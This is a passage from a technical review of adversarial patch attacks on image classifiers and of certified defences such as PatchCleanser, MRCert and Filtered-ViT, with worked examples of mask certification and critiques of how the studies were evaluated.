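However, the comparison with Li and Ji's generator is uneven, because the generator varies the patch's content as well as its position, while DOPatch's training used fixed stickers like those in the test attacks. If training and testing used the same sticker, some of the protection may come from the model learning to ignore it. A test with new stickers, or with content optimised for the retrained model, would show how much of the protection is against changes in position.

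### An attack that training barely weakened

Wei and colleagues' 2022 study of joint optimisation had much less encouraging results. They retrained face-recognition models on patches from Li and Ji's generator and attacked the retrained models with the same generator, then repeated the test with their own joint method. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
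|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, before training | 100.0% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Generator, after training | 51.5% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Joint method, before training | 96.7% | 72.1% | 62.5% |
| Joint method, after training | 94.0% | 72.7% | 59.7% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to where the patches are placed. The generator's patches usually lie on the eyes, nose or mouth, so adversarial training can prepare a model for patches there. The joint method can place patches anywhere on the face except those features, and Wei and colleagues argue that adversarial training cannot easily cover so many positions.

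Their own figures weaken this explanation, because the range of positions was fairly narrow. On all three models, more than 80% of the joint method's patches lay between the eyebrows or on the forehead. Adversarial training can also work when positions vary widely. Rao and colleagues trained on random positions all around the edge of an image and cut the sign classifier's error by more than 80 points.

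A simpler explanation is that only one of the two attacks may have adapted to the retrained models. Wei and colleagues say they attacked these models with "the same GDPA", meaning Li and Ji's generator. If they did not retrain it, its patches were designed for the model before retraining. The joint method starts from scratch on every face and queries the retrained model as it goes, so it could adapt. Retraining the generator on each defended model would make the comparison fair.

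That would still not explain the joint method's own result, since training on its patches changed its success by less than 3 points. The training may have been too short or used too few patches, and the study does not report how much training was done. Another useful test would be to attack each retrained model with the other method. If the generator's patches also fooled a model trained on the joint method's patches, the likely cause would be weak training rather than the range of positions.

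Wei and colleagues also tested three defences that try to locate the patch and then repair or cover that part of the image, so they fail whenever they locate it wrongly. The most effective one searches for dense clusters of pixels that strongly influence the output. It lowered the joint method's success rate on ArcFace50 from 72.1% to 46.1%, but the rate on FaceNet was still 81.7%.

### Covering every position with masks

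PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions, without needing to find the patch. It works with any classifier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchCleanser's steps in detail.

The masks have to be large enough, and close enough together, that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it lies. If the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, a mask width of p + s − 1 is enough. Take an image that is a single row of ten pixels, with a patch two pixels wide and masks starting every three pixels. The masks must then be four pixels wide:

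- mask A covers pixels 1 to 4
- mask B covers pixels 4 to 7
- mask C covers pixels 7 to 10

The patch has nine possible positions, and each lies entirely under one of the masks.

Suppose the image shows a stop sign. Before any attack, the defender runs the classifier with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, which makes six predictions. If all six are "stop", the image is certified, which means the defence will output "stop" for every patched version of the image, whatever the patch contains.

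Now an attacker puts a patch on pixels 5 and 6. In the first round, the defence applies one mask at a time. Mask B hides the whole patch, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as when mask B covered the clean image, and answers "stop". Masks A and C leave the patch visible, so the attacker may control both of those answers. There are three cases:

1. If all three answers agree, they must be "stop", because mask B gives that answer.
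2. If A and C both give "yield", the defence checks the minority answer by adding each mask in turn to mask B. The patch stays hidden, all the answers are "stop", and the defence returns "stop".
3. If only A gives "yield", the defence checks that answer by adding each mask to mask A. Adding mask B hides the patch and changes the answer to "stop". The minority answer is therefore inconsistent, and the defence returns the majority answer, "stop".

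If A and C give two different wrong answers, the same checks reject both. The argument works at all nine positions, and it takes six predictions instead of a search over every position and every possible pattern.

When certification fails, the test on the clean image can still show which patch positions are safe. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which applies certified defences to classifiers that give several labels per image, marks both masks in any pair that leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose that, in the example, only the pair A and C fails. Masks A and C are marked, but every prediction involving B is still correct. The three-case argument relies only on those predictions when the patch lies under mask B, so the defence is still guaranteed to withstand patches there. The image may also be safe against patches at the other positions, but the test does not prove it.

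### Why the centre is hard to certify

Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 GTSRB images. Their patch covered 2.4% of the image, or 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image. They used a six-by-six grid of masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, which requires 666 predictions per image, counting all the pairs. An image is certified only if all 666 are correct.

With normally trained classifiers, this happened on only 1.7% to 4.8% of images because of the content the masks hid. On the smaller of the two classifiers, a single mask at the border caused about 3% error, while each of the four masks over the centre caused 50% to 59%. With the digits covered, the classifier could not distinguish speed limits of 30, 50 and 80, and it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

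These figures measure the effect of hiding part of an image without adding adversarial content, a control that many attack studies lack. They overstate the effect of a plain patch, because each mask has more than three times the patch's area. An error caused by masking one area can also invalidate the certificate for every patch position, because the prediction must stay correct when each border mask is combined with the central ones.

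Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5% on the smaller classifier and from 4.8% to 60.0% on a ResNet-50. The proof was the same as before, and accuracy rose because the models had learned to use the parts of the image still visible when the centre was covered.

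They also attacked the ResNet-50 with real patches at random positions, optimised against the undefended classifier. The defended model classified 85.7% of these images correctly. Its accuracy against the worst possible patches is therefore between 60.0%, the certified accuracy, and 85.7%, the accuracy under this fairly weak attack. An attack experiment can lower the upper limit but cannot raise the lower one, as a certificate can, because a better search might always find more errors.

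### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *MRCert* (October 2026), Zhou, Wei and colleagues compared recent certified defences using vision transformers and images of 224 by 224 pixels. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. VOT-CrossCert uses smoothing, which classifies small parts of the image separately and takes a vote. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy against one square patch at any position.

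| Dataset and patch width | PatchCURE | MRCert | VOT-CrossCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 63.5% | 57.8% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 53.4% | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| ImageNette, 16 pixels | 97.2% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| ImageNette, 32 pixels | 93.7% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR10, 16 pixels | 90.0% | 86.2% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR10, 32 pixels | 80.9% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

PatchCURE (2024) had the highest certified accuracy in all six tests. With only ten classes, a model can usually recognise an object even when two parts of the image are covered. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, nearly half the images have no correct, certified answer when a patch covers 2% of the image. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was about 81% for the two defences that use masks and 71% for the one that uses smoothing.

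MRCert gives up some certified accuracy so that it can certify answers for images that already contain a successful patch. PatchCURE can prove in advance that a clean image is safe, but it cannot certify an answer once such a patch is present. In the example, the model labels the patched sign "yield" without a mask and "stop" under mask B, and this disagreement prevents PatchCURE from issuing a certificate. MRCert applies up to four masks, which lets it both recover and certify the correct answer. On ImageNet images that a 16-pixel patch had fooled, MRCert returned a correct, certified answer 35.1% of the time, compared with 0% for PatchCURE.

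Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that a single round of masking gives certified accuracy up to 13.4% better than PatchCleanser's. Their masks overlap so that each possible patch lies under k of them. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class.

This rule, as they describe it, can return the wrong class. If a patch changes exactly k of the predictions to the same wrong class and leaves the others correct, that class appears exactly k times and the defence returns it. PatchCleanser's second round is designed to reject such answers, so the two sets of certified figures may not represent the same guarantee.

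### Limits on size, shape and number

A certificate that covers every position still holds only for certain patches. PatchCleanser's proof requires the whole patch to fit under one mask. In the ten-pixel example, a three-pixel patch on pixels 3 to 5 extends beyond both mask A and mask B, so the proof does not apply. The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and allowing for larger patches requires larger masks, which hide more of the object.

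Most studies assume a square or rectangular patch, but the patch's shape matters less than its size, because a mask that covers a square also covers any irregular patch inside it. The guarantee does not cover irregular patches in several pieces, like those that evolutionary searches can produce, if the pieces lie too far apart for one mask. *DorPatch*, by He, Ma and colleagues, exploits this limit with patches spread across the image.

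Defending against two patches takes more masks, one to cover each patch and two to check the answer. The model therefore has to classify an image correctly under every combination of four masks. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found that MRCert's model did this for 38.7% of images with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel ones. Neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

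### Defences tested only at chosen positions

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) presents a vision transformer designed to defend against several patches at once. The model first replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, to weaken patches while keeping real detail. It then applies smoothing, which has its own guarantee under the right conditions.

Suppose the classifier labels an image by a vote over 224 vertical bands, each 19 pixels wide and starting one pixel after the last, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. At worst, all 50 votes switch from the true class to the runner-up, which reduces the true class's lead by 100. If the true class leads by more than 100 votes, the patch can't change the answer at any position.

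This count is valid only if a patch cannot affect bands it does not touch. Filtered-ViT filters the image before dividing it, and the filter's output depends on neighbouring pixels and the model's attention. A patch may therefore alter pixels outside its area, which could break the guarantee. Several patches would also touch more bands than one patch would. The reported robust accuracy is better read as a result for the positions that Khanal and colleagues tested.

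Those positions were the corners of the image, which Khanal and colleagues chose because attackers may avoid the main object and because flaws in medical scans often appear near the edge. With one patch covering 1% of an ImageNet photograph, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 43.8% for an earlier smoothed transformer. With a patch in each of the four corners, the figures were 46.3% and 31.2%.

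The comparison is evidence that the filter defends against corner patches, but the corners may be among the easiest positions to defend. Corner patches were among the least effective against the undefended ResNet50 that Lovisotto and colleagues tested. The difference between corner and centre patches was much smaller for undefended transformers, but a filter that favours some parts of the image could increase it.

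Rao and colleagues' results show that testing with the patch only in a fixed corner can make a defence look effective when it is much weaker against patches elsewhere. They tested an earlier defence that rebuilds each image from a limited number of frequencies to remove the patch. On traffic signs, its robust test error was 18.2% with the patch in the corner, 83.4% at random positions and 90.2% with the four-direction search. A version that processed the image in blocks had an error of 11.8% in the corner and 79.6% under the search.
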